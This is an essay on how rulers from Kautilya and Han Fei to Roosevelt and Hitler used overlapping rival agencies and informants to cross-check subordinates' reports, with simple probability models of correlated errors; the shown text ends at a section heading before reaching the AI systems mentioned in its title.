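# Rival agencies as a ruler's check on subordinates, from Roosevelt, Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein to AI systems

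## What a ruler wants from a second report

A ruler governs through other people and learns most of what he knows from them. Tax collectors report how much they collected, and the police who look for plots also report whether they found any. One old response is to give two or more agencies the same or overlapping tasks and compare their reports. Political scientists call this redundancy. Franklin Roosevelt in the United States, Adolf Hitler in Germany, Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein in Iraq all had agencies that overlapped and competed, though for different reasons and with very different results. A newer question is whether several differently built AI systems could supply the second report without adding more human rivals.

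### Why officials hide things

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The agent is on the spot, so he knows more about the task than the principal does. This becomes a problem when the two want different things. The principal sees only the agent's report, and perhaps a result that depended partly on luck, so a lazy or dishonest agent can blame a poor result on the weather. This is the principal-agent problem, and a second report is one way to narrow the gap in knowledge behind it.

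Failure is the most common thing for subordinates to hide, and strict rulers make hiding it more tempting. *Kautilya's Arthashastra*, a Sanskrit manual of statecraft that several people probably compiled by the third century CE, tells the king to pay a superintendent eight times any increase in his department's net revenue and to charge him eight times any decrease. A superintendent who reports a shortfall of 100 coins therefore loses 800, which gives him as much reason to falsify the ledger as to work harder.

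Watching an official handle money doesn't show whether he is stealing it, because handling money is his job. Kautilya compares government servants to fish, since nobody can tell whether a fish moving under water is drinking. He lists about forty ways of embezzling, most of them false entries. An official might record money he has collected as still owing, add nights to the calendar, or write down the wrong recipient for a gift.

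Disloyalty is rarer than other failings and does the ruler more harm. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal model of rulers and their security agents, distinguishes two kinds of moral hazard, the temptation to misbehave when the ruler cannot observe the act. It calls one "corruption" and the other "politics", in which agents use political influence to enrich themselves at the ruler's expense. Some subordinates go as far as murder, but Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, cites a count of only six rulers killed by subordinates in China's Warring States period, against well over fifty in the period before it. A ruler who designs his second agency to catch assassins may learn little about more common failings.

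Power to punish does not solve any of this and can make it worse. Wintrobe (2012), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argued that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether the population really supports him. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, state the argument as a claim that repression makes an autocrat less secure by reducing information about discontent. The net effect is less certain, because the police who frighten people into faking support can also stop a revolt early. Wintrobe was writing about public feeling, but *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) extends the phrase to the true state of affairs more generally, and this wider version covers what officials report about their own work.

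### Kautilya's three spies

The oldest known remedy stated as a definite rule seems to be Kautilya's, which is to send several people to watch the same man. The king places spies around his ministers, commanders, heir apparent, collector-general and other senior officers. Some hold the royal umbrella or attend the chariot, and watch how these men behave in public. Others work as cooks, barbers and bath attendants, and watch them in private. Separate couriers carry the public and private reports to what the English translation calls institutes of espionage, whose officers send out their own spies to check them. The institutes and the wandering spies must not know each other.

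Kautilya tells the king to treat a report as reliable if three different sources give exactly the same version, and to punish the spies in secret or dismiss them if the sources often differ. He does not list the three sources, but the public watchers, the household watchers and the institutes' own checkers seem to fit the passage best.

The reasoning works well for detailed reports. If a minister met a foreign envoy, accurate reports will give the same night and place, but a spy who invents a meeting can choose among hundreds of nights and places, so three separate inventions would hardly ever match. The reasoning works much less well when spies report nothing, because three spies who saw nothing hand in the same reports as three who were paid to say so.

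Kautilya does not discuss a problem with the penalty. A spy who is punished for differing from colleagues he has never met has a reason to report whatever he expects them to report, which will often be the current rumour at court. Doing so can make his reports agree with theirs more often, even if he has investigated nothing.

Kautilya applies similar thinking to money. When district accountants arrive with their sealed books, the treasury keeps them apart so that they cannot align their stories, but it cannot check one book against another because each covers a different district. When embezzlement is suspected, investigators compare independent reports on the same matter by questioning the treasurer, the receiver, the payer and the person who caused the payment one by one. A public proclamation also invites anyone the suspect has harmed to come forward. Informants who prove a theft earn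 a sixth of the sum, or a twelfth if they work for the government, and those who fail to prove it face a fine or a beating.

He had another method that needs no second report. A priest whom the king has dismissed, apparently as a pretence, uses spies to propose to each minister that they replace the king. The king already knows how an honest minister should answer, so he can test one minister at a time. The test shows him whether a minister stays loyal under temptation, but it doesn't help him learn about other matters, such as the state of the canals.

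### Four reasons to keep two agencies

A ruler may give two agencies the same job to check one's reports against the other's, or mainly because he fears a coup. The two arrangements look alike on an organisation chart, so it is easy to mistake a guard against a coup for a system of gathering information. How the ruler used the overlap is better evidence of his purpose than the fact that the agencies overlapped.

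| Purpose | What the ruler does with the overlap | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Puts one question to two offices and compares the answers | Two reports on the same matter reach him before a decision; he asks about a discrepancy; sometimes he changes his mind |
| Protection against coups | Keeps armed forces that could fight one another | Separate commands and recruits, often with troops near the capital; each force watches the others' officers |
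| Competition in performance | Rewards the office with the better results | A stated measure of success; money, promotions or new tasks go to the winner |
| Divided subordinates | Leaves boundaries vague so that officials quarrel and need him | Disputes over jurisdiction travel up to him; he delays rulings and separates allies; nobody compares the contents of reports |

Scholars call the use of rival forces to prevent coups counterbalancing, and have compared it across many countries. Of the uses a ruler has for rival agencies, it has the least to do with information. A guard division meant to fight the army needs weapons and a separate chain of command, but it doesn't need information about matters such as the harvest.

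The other purposes can conflict. Offices that compete for a reward have reason to make their own figures look better than they are. Officials whom the ruler has set against each other will tell him a lot about their rivals, but much of it will be slander. Kautilya saw a similar problem with his superintendents, who "eat up" the revenue when they act together and "mar the work" when they quarrel. He wanted them to do neither, but he offers little advice on how to achieve this beyond using spies, transfers and several temporary heads for each department.

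One agency can serve more than one purpose, and what a ruler or his admirers say about his motives is weak evidence. The best sign that he wanted information is that he followed up when reports disagreed. If the files hold thousands of denunciations but no sign that anyone compared them, he more likely wanted to divide his subordinates or protect himself from a coup. Secret services also destroy records, though, so the absence of comparisons in the files is weaker evidence than their presence.

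### When a second report is worth having

A second report helps the ruler only if its source is independent of the first, meaning that an error or lie in one makes an error or lie in the other no more likely. If two ministries copy their grain figures from the same provincial ledger, any error in the ledger will appear in both reports. Kautilya's auditors partly addressed this problem by checking each receipt against the place, the time, the person who paid and the officer who received the money. The payer, at least, was outside the office under suspicion.

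The sources must also not collude on what to withhold or how to align their stories. Han Fei, who wrote advice for Chinese rulers in the third century BCE, thought rulers were very easy to fool in this way. In *Precautions Within the Palace* he describes high ministers who pretend to be at odds while secretly acting as each other's informants. A ruler who believes the quarrel is real will wrongly think his sources are independent.

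Han Fei's next chapter attacks the practice of using men without office to check men who hold it. The ruler assumes that the two groups' interests clash, but Han Fei argues that the ruler falls under the power of the checkers, and that the men he wants to check today are the ones he used yesterday to check somebody else. This is a serious objection, since every inspector is also an agent with something to hide. A second inspector may still be useful, but appointing one does not end the problem. How much he helps depends on whether he and the first man can strike a bargain, which economists have since modelled formally.

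A truthful report must then reach the ruler. A gatekeeper who decides which papers and visitors get through can turn ten independent sources into one. Xenophon, in *Cyropaedia*, his idealised life of the Persian king Cyrus, denies that the king had a single official "eye". He argues that one man would see little, that people would know to beware of him, and that everyone else would take his appointment as a sign to stop paying attention. In his account, the king listened to anyone who claimed to have seen something important, and he rewarded useful news. Xenophon doesn't mention comparing these reports, so his scheme, though older than Kautilya's rule and similar to it, lacks that rule's test for false reports.

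A ruler can also keep a channel open and learn nothing from it. Han Fei describes a minister who says, before presenting a plan, that anyone who questions it must be jealous. The ruler then discounts any criticism, and the critics keep quiet because they expect this. Han Fei's remedy was to hold ministers accountable for their silence as well as their words.

Finally, the ruler has to want the answer and act on it. If he punishes the person who brings bad news, or ignores a discrepancy, his agents learn that a candid second report is not worth the risk. He also cannot easily replace their reports by ground-truthing, which means going to see for himself or sending someone to look. Han Fei, in a passage that Pines translates, warns that a ruler who inspected all his officials in person would not have enough time in the day, and that underlings would embellish whatever he looked at. Han Fei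 preferred "laws and methods" that match results to promises. Pines doubts that this solves the problem, because the data on results would still have to come from the ministers and aides Han Fei distrusts.

### How much a second source helps

Suppose that each of two inspectors misses a theft with probability p, and that the king learns of it if either one reports it. What he needs to know is how often both miss. Let X equal 1 when the first inspector fails and 0 when he does not, and let Y do the same for his colleague. The probability that both fail is the average of X times Y. That average equals the product of the two separate averages, p times p, plus the covariance, which is the correlation r multiplied by the variance p(1 − p). So:

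P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

For inspectors who each miss 30% of thefts, p is 0.3 and the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21r.

| Correlation r | Both fail | Second fails when the first has failed | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% | 21% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

One inspector alone misses 30% of cases. Adding a second whose errors are independent of the first's cuts that by 21 percentage points. The benefit shrinks in direct proportion to r, the correlation between their errors, so the cut is 10.5 points at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1. More accurate inspectors can make up for correlated errors, but at r = 0.5 each would have to nearly halve his own miss rate, from 30% to about 15.6%, for the pair to do as well as two independent inspectors who miss 30% each.

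Rival inspectors could in principle do better than independent ones. If each looks hardest where the other has been careless, r falls below zero. At p = 0.3, the best a ruler could hope for from setting two agencies against each other is an r of about −0.43, where each catches everything the other misses.

The king cannot observe r directly, because it concerns failures that nobody has told him about, but he can see how often the two reports differ. If they rarely differ, both inspectors may be good, or both may be wrong in the same cases. He can tell which only from cases where the truth came out some other way. Kautilya's penalty for spies who often differ makes this harder, because it reduces disagreement whatever the cause.

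The formula also covers only missed offences. A king who acts on any single report will miss fewer of them but punish more innocent people. Kautilya's demand for three matching reports has the opposite effect. If three independent spies each miss a real plot 30% of the time, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases and all three detect it in only 34.3%. Their reports conflict in the remaining 63%. The rule therefore protects ministers from false charges better than it protects the king from plots, unless he investigates further when the reports conflict.

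Assuming a fixed r is more reasonable when inspectors are tired than when they are dishonest. Two customs officers may make unrelated mistakes for years and then agree to split the proceeds of one large shipment. For that shipment r is 1, but a king who had estimated r from their routine errors would have thought he was safe.

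## Roosevelt's overlapping agencies, 1933 to 1945

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, when more than twelve million Americans were out of work, according to the Miller Center's *Franklin D. Roosevelt*. He responded to the Depression, and later to the war, largely by creating new agencies. Many of them reported directly to him and encroached on the cabinet departments' responsibilities, according to Brookings' *Organizing the Presidency*. Officials therefore often had rivals doing part of the same job. Roosevelt learned a good deal from these rivalries and from private informants, but in the case where his separate sources agreed most closely, he did the opposite of what they advised.

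### Rivals, informants and questions he could already answer

In *The Coming of the New Deal*, the historian Arthur Schlesinger treated the overlap as a technique. In his account, Roosevelt gave officials incomplete authority and left the boundaries between their offices vague, so two officials who claimed the same programme had to bring the dispute to him. This kept the big decisions in his hands and let him hear the case against a plan from somebody who knew the subject and wanted the plan to fail. Schlesinger admitted the method caused waste and trouble but thought it tested subordinates and prevented stagnation.

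Steelman and Kreager, in *The Executive Office as Administrative Coordinator*, discuss critics' complaint that Roosevelt could not fire people and that he let an office decline while he set up a parallel one to take over its work. They consider this a skill, because a small problem becomes a big one once a president takes official notice of it. But if Roosevelt had already stopped listening to one of the two offices, the overlap did little to help him compare their reports.

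Roosevelt's private informants are better evidence that he wanted a second account. Rowling (1974) points out in *Franklin Roosevelt's advisory system* that before 1939 the law gave the president only a small personal staff, so some of his advisers held posts in the agencies while really working for him. Roosevelt could ask them what was going on in an agency without asking its head. His wife Eleanor also toured the country and told him what she had seen, so he could check what others told him against the observations of someone he trusted.

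Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, interviewed one of Roosevelt's aides for *Presidential Power* (1960). The aide said that when Roosevelt asked him to look into something complicated, he would dig for a couple of days, come back with his best discovery, and find that the president already knew it, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt usually didn't say where he had got his information. After this happened once or twice, the aide became very careful about his facts.

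The method works because the aide cannot tell which of his reports Roosevelt is able to check. Suppose that an aide gains an amount G if he shades a report and gets away with it, and loses an amount L if the president catches him. If the president already knows the truth on a share q of the questions he asks, shading pays on average only when:

(1 − q) × G > q × L, or equivalently q < G / (G + L)

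If exposure hurts the aide four times as much as a successful lie helps him, he does better to tell the truth once the chance of exposure exceeds one in five. A president who has a second source on more than a fifth of his questions can therefore keep the aide honest on all of them. But if the aide learns which questions those are, he can tell the truth on those and lie about the rest. If he learns who the source is, the two can agree on a story beforehand.

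This calculation assumes that the second source is right. When that source is wrong, an honest aide gets the blame and may start guessing what the president has already heard, as Kautilya's spies had reason to guess at one another's reports. Neustadt's story is also one aide's recollection, which is good evidence that the aide became careful but weaker evidence that this helped Roosevelt make better decisions.

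### Ickes against Hopkins

Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, ran the Public Works Administration from 1933. It paid for large, lasting structures such as dams and bridges, mostly through private contractors, and Ickes reviewed the contracts slowly because he feared graft. Harry Hopkins, a former social worker, took charge of the Works Progress Administration in 1935. He wanted to move people from relief into jobs quickly, so he favoured smaller projects that spent most of their money on wages. The two agencies' work overlapped, since either could build a school or a road.

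Roosevelt tried to divide the work by cost and send the expensive projects to Ickes, but Hopkins's agency could get round the limit by splitting a large project into small ones. The two men kept quarrelling, and each had good reason to tell the president about the other's waste or delay. Roosevelt could also compare how many people each agency had put to work for a given sum. That comparison favoured Hopkins because he was trying to create jobs, while Ickes's projects included dams, whose benefits arrive over decades.

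The rivalry between Ickes and Hopkins gave Roosevelt two policies to choose from and an informed critic of each. It helped him much less in checking facts, since the two men would have disagreed even if both had been perfectly honest. It fits best under competition in performance, though they disagreed on what counted as success. Roosevelt gave Hopkins the larger share of the new relief money in 1935 and kept Ickes in the cabinet.

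### Wallace against Jones

During the war, the Board of Economic Warfare under Vice President Henry Wallace decided which raw materials the government should buy abroad. Jesse Jones, the Secretary of Commerce, controlled the money through the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Wallace wanted to buy quickly, and Jones wanted to bargain over the price. In June 1943 Wallace publicly accused Jones of holding up vital supplies, and Jones replied publicly. Roosevelt abolished the Board in July and gave its work, together with Jones's foreign purchasing companies, to a new office headed by neither man.

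Steelman and Kreager call this an "ambivalent settlement" and report that many staff resigned from both agencies and that the resulting mess took months to clear up. Their claim that Jones lost the chairmanship of the whole Corporation seems too strong, since he kept his main lending powers until 1945.

Wallace and Jones had overlapping jobs, but neither could complete a purchase without the other, unlike two inspectors who can each catch a thief alone. If each office independently held up 30% of purchases, only 49% would go through without delay (0.7 × 0.7). If either office could have bought the goods alone, only 9% would have been delayed (0.3 × 0.3). Roosevelt heard two accounts of why supplies were late, but he let the dispute run for more than a year, then took the work away from both men without ruling on who was right.

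### Separate reports on Japanese Americans

The reports on Japanese Americans come closer to a real cross-check, because several offices addressed the same question. Roosevelt wanted to know whether people of Japanese descent on the West Coast would spy or commit sabotage in a war with Japan.

John Franklin Carter, a newspaper columnist, ran a secret intelligence unit for Roosevelt. The CIA's *John Franklin Carter's Career as FDR's Private Intelligence Operative*, an article by Steve Usdin, describes how Roosevelt approved the unit in February 1941 on condition that the White House could deny any connection with it. The unit's reports varied widely in quality. One claimed that the Soviet Union had hidden 8,300 planes in underground hangars for an attack on Japan, while another accurately described Soviet mistreatment of Polish prisoners. Roosevelt sometimes shared Carter's material with other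 agencies. He had Carter show his first report, on raw materials in occupied Belgium, to the Army, the Navy, the State Department and the British embassy. He also told the chief of the Army Air Forces to respond to Carter's suggestion that bombing Japanese volcanoes would set off earthquakes.

In the autumn of 1941 Carter sent Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman, to the West Coast, where he spent about a week in each of three naval districts. Carter forwarded the findings to Roosevelt on 7 November in *Memorandum on C.B. Munson's Report 'Japanese on the West Coast'* (1941). Munson expected some sabotage, mostly by agents from Japan, but no armed uprising. Each district had 250 to 300 suspects under surveillance, but intelligence officers privately thought only 50 or 60 of them were really dangerous. The people Munson consulted thought 90 to 98% of the Nisei, the American-born children of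 Japanese immigrants, were loyal, excluding those educated in Japan.

A federal commission later reviewed the decision to remove Japanese Americans from the coast, and the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066* reproduces the commission's chapter on the intelligence. The commission thought Roosevelt might have read only Carter's one-page summary, which quoted five passages from Munson's report. One called most local Japanese loyal, but the others mentioned human bombs, sabotage, spying on ship movements and unguarded dams. Carter left out the loyalty percentages and the small number of dangerous suspects. Although he agreed with Munson, his selection made the report seem more alarming than it was.

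Naval intelligence had its own expert in Los Angeles, Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle, who had studied Japanese for three years in Tokyo and had informants among the Nisei. In the *Ringle Report on Japanese Internment* (1942), he estimated that at least 75% of the Nisei were loyal and that fewer than 3% of all Japanese in the country might act as saboteurs or agents. One copy of his report gives the latter figure as "about 300" people, while the commission gives 3,500. The larger figure fits better, since 3% of the 127,000 people he counted on the mainland is about 3,800. He wanted the authorities to judge people individually, but he also advised detaining many of the Kibei, American citizens who had grown up in Japan.

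Shortly before the final decision, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told Attorney General Francis Biddle that he doubted the Nisei would stay loyal if Japan invaded, but thought the demand for mass removal came from political pressure rather than an analysis of the facts. The National Park Service chapter records that he also passed on the opinions of his field offices. Los Angeles was noncommittal and San Francisco dismissive, while San Diego and Seattle strongly favoured removal.

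None of the three sources recommended removing everyone, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been independent. Munson had relied heavily on Navy and FBI officers, and he had decided against sampling Japanese Americans because he thought white experts already knew more than he could learn in three weeks. In a second report, *Report and Suggestions Regarding Handling Japanese Question on the Coast*, Munson (1941) wrote that Ringle and Robert Shivers, the FBI's man in Honolulu, had best summed up the views he had collected. The Navy then asked Ringle for his own views on the Japanese Americans Munson had described, and Ringle added in his reply that he "heartily agrees" with Munson's reports. Ringle also shared his informants with the FBI, so if those informants had misled him, the same mistake could have reached Washington through all three sources.

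In January 1942 Carter proposed an intelligence service made up of teams that did not know of one another's existence. According to the CIA article, he called this using "ignorance in the place of secrecy". It might have helped, because the teams could not have consulted each other, though they might still have interviewed the same people.

Collusion was a smaller worry because Hoover disliked Carter, whom he later called a "crackpot", and was unlikely to have joined him in a false report. The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 also provided an outside test. Munson wrote afterwards that Shivers must now know whether he had been right, and that if Shivers said he had been wrong, Munson's report belonged "in the ashcan". Shivers told the official inquiry that there had been no sabotage in Hawaii during the raid, although he expected old loyalties to revive if Japan won a decisive victory.

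Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, claimed the opposite. After a short visit to Hawaii, he told reporters on 15 December that a fifth column, meaning secret helpers of the enemy, had done highly effective work there. His official report the next day mentioned spying by Japanese consular officers but no fifth column. The same day, Carter (1941), in *Memorandum on Summary of West Coast and Honolulu Reports by Munson, etc*, pointed out this discrepancy, so Roosevelt knew about it and had a likely explanation almost at once. According to the National Park Service chapter, nobody at the top of the government promptly corrected Knox.

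General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the West Coast, recommended removing people of Japanese ancestry. He conceded that no sabotage had occurred but took its absence as a sign that it was coming. More reports of loyal behaviour could not refute this argument, because each week without sabotage seemed to support it.

On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the Army exclude anyone it chose from designated areas. The Army used it to force more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes. The War Department wanted this power but was not among the agencies responsible for intelligence on the subject. The National Archives' *Ending the Exclusion*, a later chapter from the same commission, describes the policy as "born of political pressure". Another accurate report would probably have made little difference, because Roosevelt already had several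 and did not act on them.

### Clear lines of authority or managed debate

In 1936, Roosevelt appointed Louis Brownlow and two political scientists to study the executive branch. The Brownlow Committee's *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (1937) argued that nobody could keep up with over 100 separate major agencies, and that the workload might force a president to make decisions with incomplete information. It recommended merging the agencies into a few large departments and giving the president up to six aides with "a passion for anonymity". These aides would gather information from the departments before the president made a decision and inform the departments afterward. They would have no power to give orders and would not stand between the president and his department heads.

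The committee based its case on the president's limited time. Two reports help him only if somebody compares them, and each additional agency leaves less time for that. Congress was suspicious of the plan and passed a weaker version in 1939, and Roosevelt then set up the Executive Office of the President.

Alexander George, a political scientist, argued in a 1972 article on foreign policy that presidents benefit when advisers disagree, but he did not expect useful disagreement to arise on its own. His remedy, multiple advocacy, requires advisers with roughly comparable influence, competence and information, a president who takes part, and enough time for a proper debate. A custodian who promotes no policy of his own oversees the process, strengthening any side that lacks staff or standing and bringing in views that nobody has represented. In February 1942, such a custodian would have had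 to make sure that Ringle's argument reached Roosevelt with as much force as DeWitt's.

George's method gives up some of what Roosevelt gained from secrecy. Advisers who meet can find the holes in each other's evidence, but they can also settle on a compromise before the president hears the disagreement. Secret sources cannot easily do either, so the president has to do more of the comparing himself. The historian David Reynolds, in *Roosevelt's use of information*, says that Roosevelt made sure nobody else had the whole picture, and also that detail bored him. This combination was risky because if he missed a discrepancy, there might have been nobody else who could notice it.

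*Bitter Harvest* (Dickinson, 1996) defends rivalry more narrowly than Schlesinger did, arguing that competition made the president's staff easier to manage, while nonpartisan staff agencies supplied the information Roosevelt needed. If this is right, rivalry deserves less credit for keeping Roosevelt informed than Schlesinger gave it. The book also treats the Brownlow report as one of the fullest statements of Roosevelt's own response to the growing demands on him. Roosevelt complained that giving him assistants without the authority to reorganise the government was like giving him an envelope with no letter in it.

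Brookings describes how John F. Kennedy adapted Roosevelt's model and credits it with attracting able people and raising the level of debate. His administration failed at the Bay of Pigs and handled the Cuban missile crisis successfully, but too many other things differed between the two cases to say how much the model contributed to either outcome.

### Design and improvisation

Historians of Nazi Germany similarly disagree about whether Hitler planned his government's disorder or let it develop through neglect. For Roosevelt, the answer seems to vary from one part of the system to another.

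Much of the overlap between agencies looks improvised. Roosevelt created them in emergencies, disliked dismissing people and had few staff of his own to coordinate the results. His support for the Brownlow plan suggests that he did not want to keep the departments disorganized, although he may still have enjoyed rivalry among his advisers. He also set boundaries when overlap caused problems. After vague instructions led the FBI and the Army to fight over control of intelligence, he signed a directive in January 1942 that gave the FBI responsibility for the whole of the Americas.

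Roosevelt's use of informants looks more deliberate. Carter's unit needed secret money and a cover story, and Roosevelt kept it running alongside other unofficial intelligence operations under Vincent Astor and Nelson Rockefeller. According to the CIA article, however, the unit was Carter's idea and he asked for the job. Roosevelt seems to have readily accepted new sources offered to him, but that doesn't necessarily mean he had a plan for comparing them.

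### What an elected president hears anyway

Roosevelt also had sources of information that he had not appointed and could not dismiss. Members of Congress could question officials, and newspapers could print what Wallace and Jones said about each other. His own officials could warn him against a popular policy. On 2 February 1942 James Rowe, an assistant attorney general, told Roosevelt, through his secretary, of "tremendous public pressure" to remove the Japanese from California. He warned, as *The Munson Memos* quotes him, that the removal would be one of the great mass exoduses of history. The government could also survey the public. *West Coast Reactions to Japanese* (1942), a small exploratory survey by the Office of Facts and Figures, found that about half of those interviewed were concerned about the Japanese in California, some of them only moderately. An autocrat who censors newspapers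 and controls elections loses much of this information, and so depends more on what his agencies tell him.

An official who lost a quarrel under Roosevelt could lose his post, but often kept it. Wallace remained vice president until his term ended and then took over Jones's job at the Commerce Department. Such mild penalties make L small in the inequality above, so a president needs a second source on more of his questions to keep his aides honest. If an aide would lose only as much from exposure as he would gain from a successful lie, the threshold rises from a fifth to a half. A ruler who shoots officials for lying makes L very large, but if he also shoots them for honest failures, he raises G too, because hiding a failure may save an official's life. Roosevelt's officials had less reason to hide their failures because they risked less by admitting them.

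Elections and a free press did not guarantee that the president would get good information or use it. West Coast newspapers ran Knox's claim under headlines such as "Fifth Column Treachery Told". The first-generation immigrants could not vote because the law barred them from becoming citizens, and many of their children were too young to vote. In May 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, recommended ending the exclusion, but according to the National Archives chapter, Roosevelt acted only after winning the November election.

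## Rival offices under Hitler, 1933 to 1945

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about five weeks before Roosevelt took office. Within eighteen months he had banned all other parties and taken control of the newspapers, so he no longer heard from the kind of critics an elected president cannot avoid. Many offices under him had overlapping powers. Historians call this polycracy, meaning rule through several rival power centres with unclear boundaries. The rivals gave Hitler a choice of plans and plenty of complaints about one another, but seldom two independent reports on the same matter.

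### Who ran the economy

In August 1934 an association of grocers in Chemnitz, Saxony, told its members in a circular that two ministers in Berlin were fighting over them and that nobody knew who would win. *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39* (Volckart 2003) quotes the circular from the Economics Ministry's files. The ministry had put food retailers into a compulsory association, which about 130,000 firms had joined by July. The Reich Sustenance Corporation, a compulsory body for food producers and traders under the agriculture minister, Walther Darré, also claimed the retailers. One of its officials reminded the association's representatives that Germany still had concentration camps and said he would make sure they spent some weeks there.

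Whoever controlled a trade could regulate it and collect subscriptions from it. By 1938 the Corporation supported 20,000 to 30,000 functionaries and spent over 70 million marks a year on its organisation, so it had good reason to want more members.

The Labour Front, the Nazi replacement for the trade unions, had similar ambitions. Its leader, Robert Ley, later admitted that he had started without a finished programme. Hitler had told him to take over the unions, and he then had to work out what to do with them. In October 1934 Hitler signed a declaration Ley had drafted, which gave the Labour Front the right to settle disputes between employers and workers. Nobody had consulted the Economics Ministry or the Labour Ministry, and both protested. By June 1936 Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, was complaining to Ley that Labour Front officials were telling people the Front would soon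 absorb the ministry's organisation for trade and industry.

That summer Hitler created a third rival. Rearmament was using up the foreign currency that Germany needed for imports, and Schacht wanted to slow rearmament down. Hitler wrote a memorandum demanding that the economy be ready for war within four years, and put Hermann Göring in charge of a Four Year Plan to get it ready. Kershaw, in *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), calls the memorandum the only major policy document Hitler composed himself in his twelve years in power. Hitler gave copies to Göring and the war minister, and much later to Albert Speer, but not to Schacht, who was the obvious person to ask whether Germany could afford the plan.

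Schacht resigned from the ministry in 1937 but remained president of the central bank. In January 1939 he and his fellow directors warned Hitler in writing that government spending was endangering the currency. The warning was well informed, came from outside Göring's organisation and reached Hitler directly, but he dismissed Schacht within two weeks.

Volckart thinks Hitler probably knew the competing programmes quite well, because their sponsors explained them to him in the hope that he would choose them. Volckart also cites the argument that agents have less of an information advantage over their ruler when their responsibilities overlap. But a sponsor has no similar reason to report how badly his plan is going, and a ruler most needs a second source for this information.

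### Plan or neglect

The argument that nobody planned this confusion grew out of the idea of polycracy, which Hachtmann's *Polykratie* (2018) traces to Franz Neumann, a German exile. Neumann's *Behemoth* (1942) described four groups (the party, the army, industry and the civil service) that each made and enforced their own rules and bargained informally with the others. Martin Broszat developed the argument in 1969, claiming that Hitler kept giving new tasks to special commissioners who answered only to him, and that they gradually broke up the ordinary administration. Hans Mommsen went further and called Hitler a weak dictator on questions that needed a fundamental decision.

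Hüttenberger's German article of 1976, translated into Spanish as *Policracia nacionalsocialista* (1992), did most to give the word "polycracy" its present meaning. He defines it as a situation in which power develops without a plan as the strength of the rivals changes, rather than resting on a constitution that everyone accepts. On this view, the overlaps were left over from earlier struggles and nobody designed them.

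The opposing view is that Hitler deliberately stirred up rivalries among his subordinates in order to rule them. Klaus Hildebrand, one of its defenders, also feared that describing the regime as a polycracy would play down the dictatorship and sideline questions of guilt. The historian Philippe Burrin, in *Le Führer dans le système nazi*, accepts neither side completely. He argues that Hitler ran foreign policy and the war himself and followed anti-Jewish policy closely, which a weak dictator would not have done. But Burrin thinks calculation is too simple an explanation for the disorder. Hitler believed that struggle selects the strongest, so he saw quarrels among his lieutenants as healthy, and he preferred personal loyalty to legal rules about who did what.

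Kershaw also finds no systematic policy of divide and rule. He points instead to Hitler's working habits, which Fritz Wiedemann, one of his adjutants, described after the war. Hitler disliked studying documents, sometimes settled important matters without asking for the file, and thought many problems would sort themselves out if nobody interfered. He also needed to look infallible, so he tended to wait until somebody had won a quarrel before taking a side.

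Some evidence suggests that Hitler meant his offices to overlap. He undermined his interior minister's attempts to unify the administration, and he watched for any favourite who was gaining too much power. But he had run the party in the same loose way before 1933, when he had no state to divide. Most likely he did not plan the overlaps but left them alone because they were convenient. In either case, there is little sign outside military matters that he asked why two reports differed, as a ruler who wanted better information would have done.

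### Competing to please

Kershaw explains the regime's energy with an idea from a routine speech that Werner Willikens, a senior official in the food ministry, gave in February 1934. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended to achieve, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. He said that anyone who did this well might one day find that his work had suddenly become law.

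An official who acted on this advice guessed what Hitler wanted, did it before a rival could, and hoped for approval afterwards. Kershaw gives the example of Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, the party governors of two regions that Germany annexed from Poland. Hitler asked only that they be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. The two then competed to report success first.

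The result depended partly on who counted as German, and the governors had a large say in this. Forster registered Poles as Germans in large groups, while Greiser applied stricter racial tests and relied more on expulsion and murder. Greiser complained to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, about Forster's methods. Rivalry ought to produce hostile second reports like this one, which was largely accurate, but Forster kept his post and his method.

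Officials also guessed what Hitler wanted instead of asking him. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Others objected and thought Hitler should be consulted. Greiser replied that this was unnecessary, since Hitler had recently told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

Economists have described similar behaviour as a trade. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe applied their theory of bureaucracy to the Nazi state in 1986, in an article that *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004) summarises. In their model, superiors get what they want by letting parts of the bureaucracy compete and by exchanging "informal payments" for subordinates' "informal services" over time. Mixon (2019) counts rapid promotion and perks among the payments. No court would enforce such a bargain, so in the model it depends on trust between superiors and subordinates, through what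 *Vertical and Horizontal Trust Networks in Bureaucracies* calls "vertical trust networks".

Volckart tested a version of this on the Economics Ministry, the Labour Ministry, the Labour Front and the Sustenance Corporation between 1933 and 1939. Since Hitler was the only buyer, the model predicts that the offices would fit their programmes ever more closely to his wishes and accept smaller rewards. Volckart found that the offices did trade programmes and political support for powers that brought in money, but they did not adjust their programmes. Once Göring had the Four Year Plan, Schacht didn't try to compete with him by proposing a more radical plan for self-sufficiency, and Darré responded to his decline by retreating further into his ideology of blood and soil.

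Volckart attributes this to how Hitler treated winners and losers. Losers usually kept their titles and incomes, so they had little reason to work out what he wanted. He also tended to back whichever office had taken over a field most ruthlessly, so the heads of the offices put their ingenuity into takeovers. This would also explain why they stayed with Hitler, whether or not they felt any loyalty to him.

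Volckart's result seems to conflict with Kershaw's, but they studied different subjects. Hitler's wishes about race were clear enough for officials to guess, while his economic aims were vague. Volckart's evidence also covers only four offices and stops in 1939, before most of the killing that Breton and Wintrobe wanted to explain. The two accounts agree that officials expected to act first and receive approval later.

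### Why more zeal did not bring more truth

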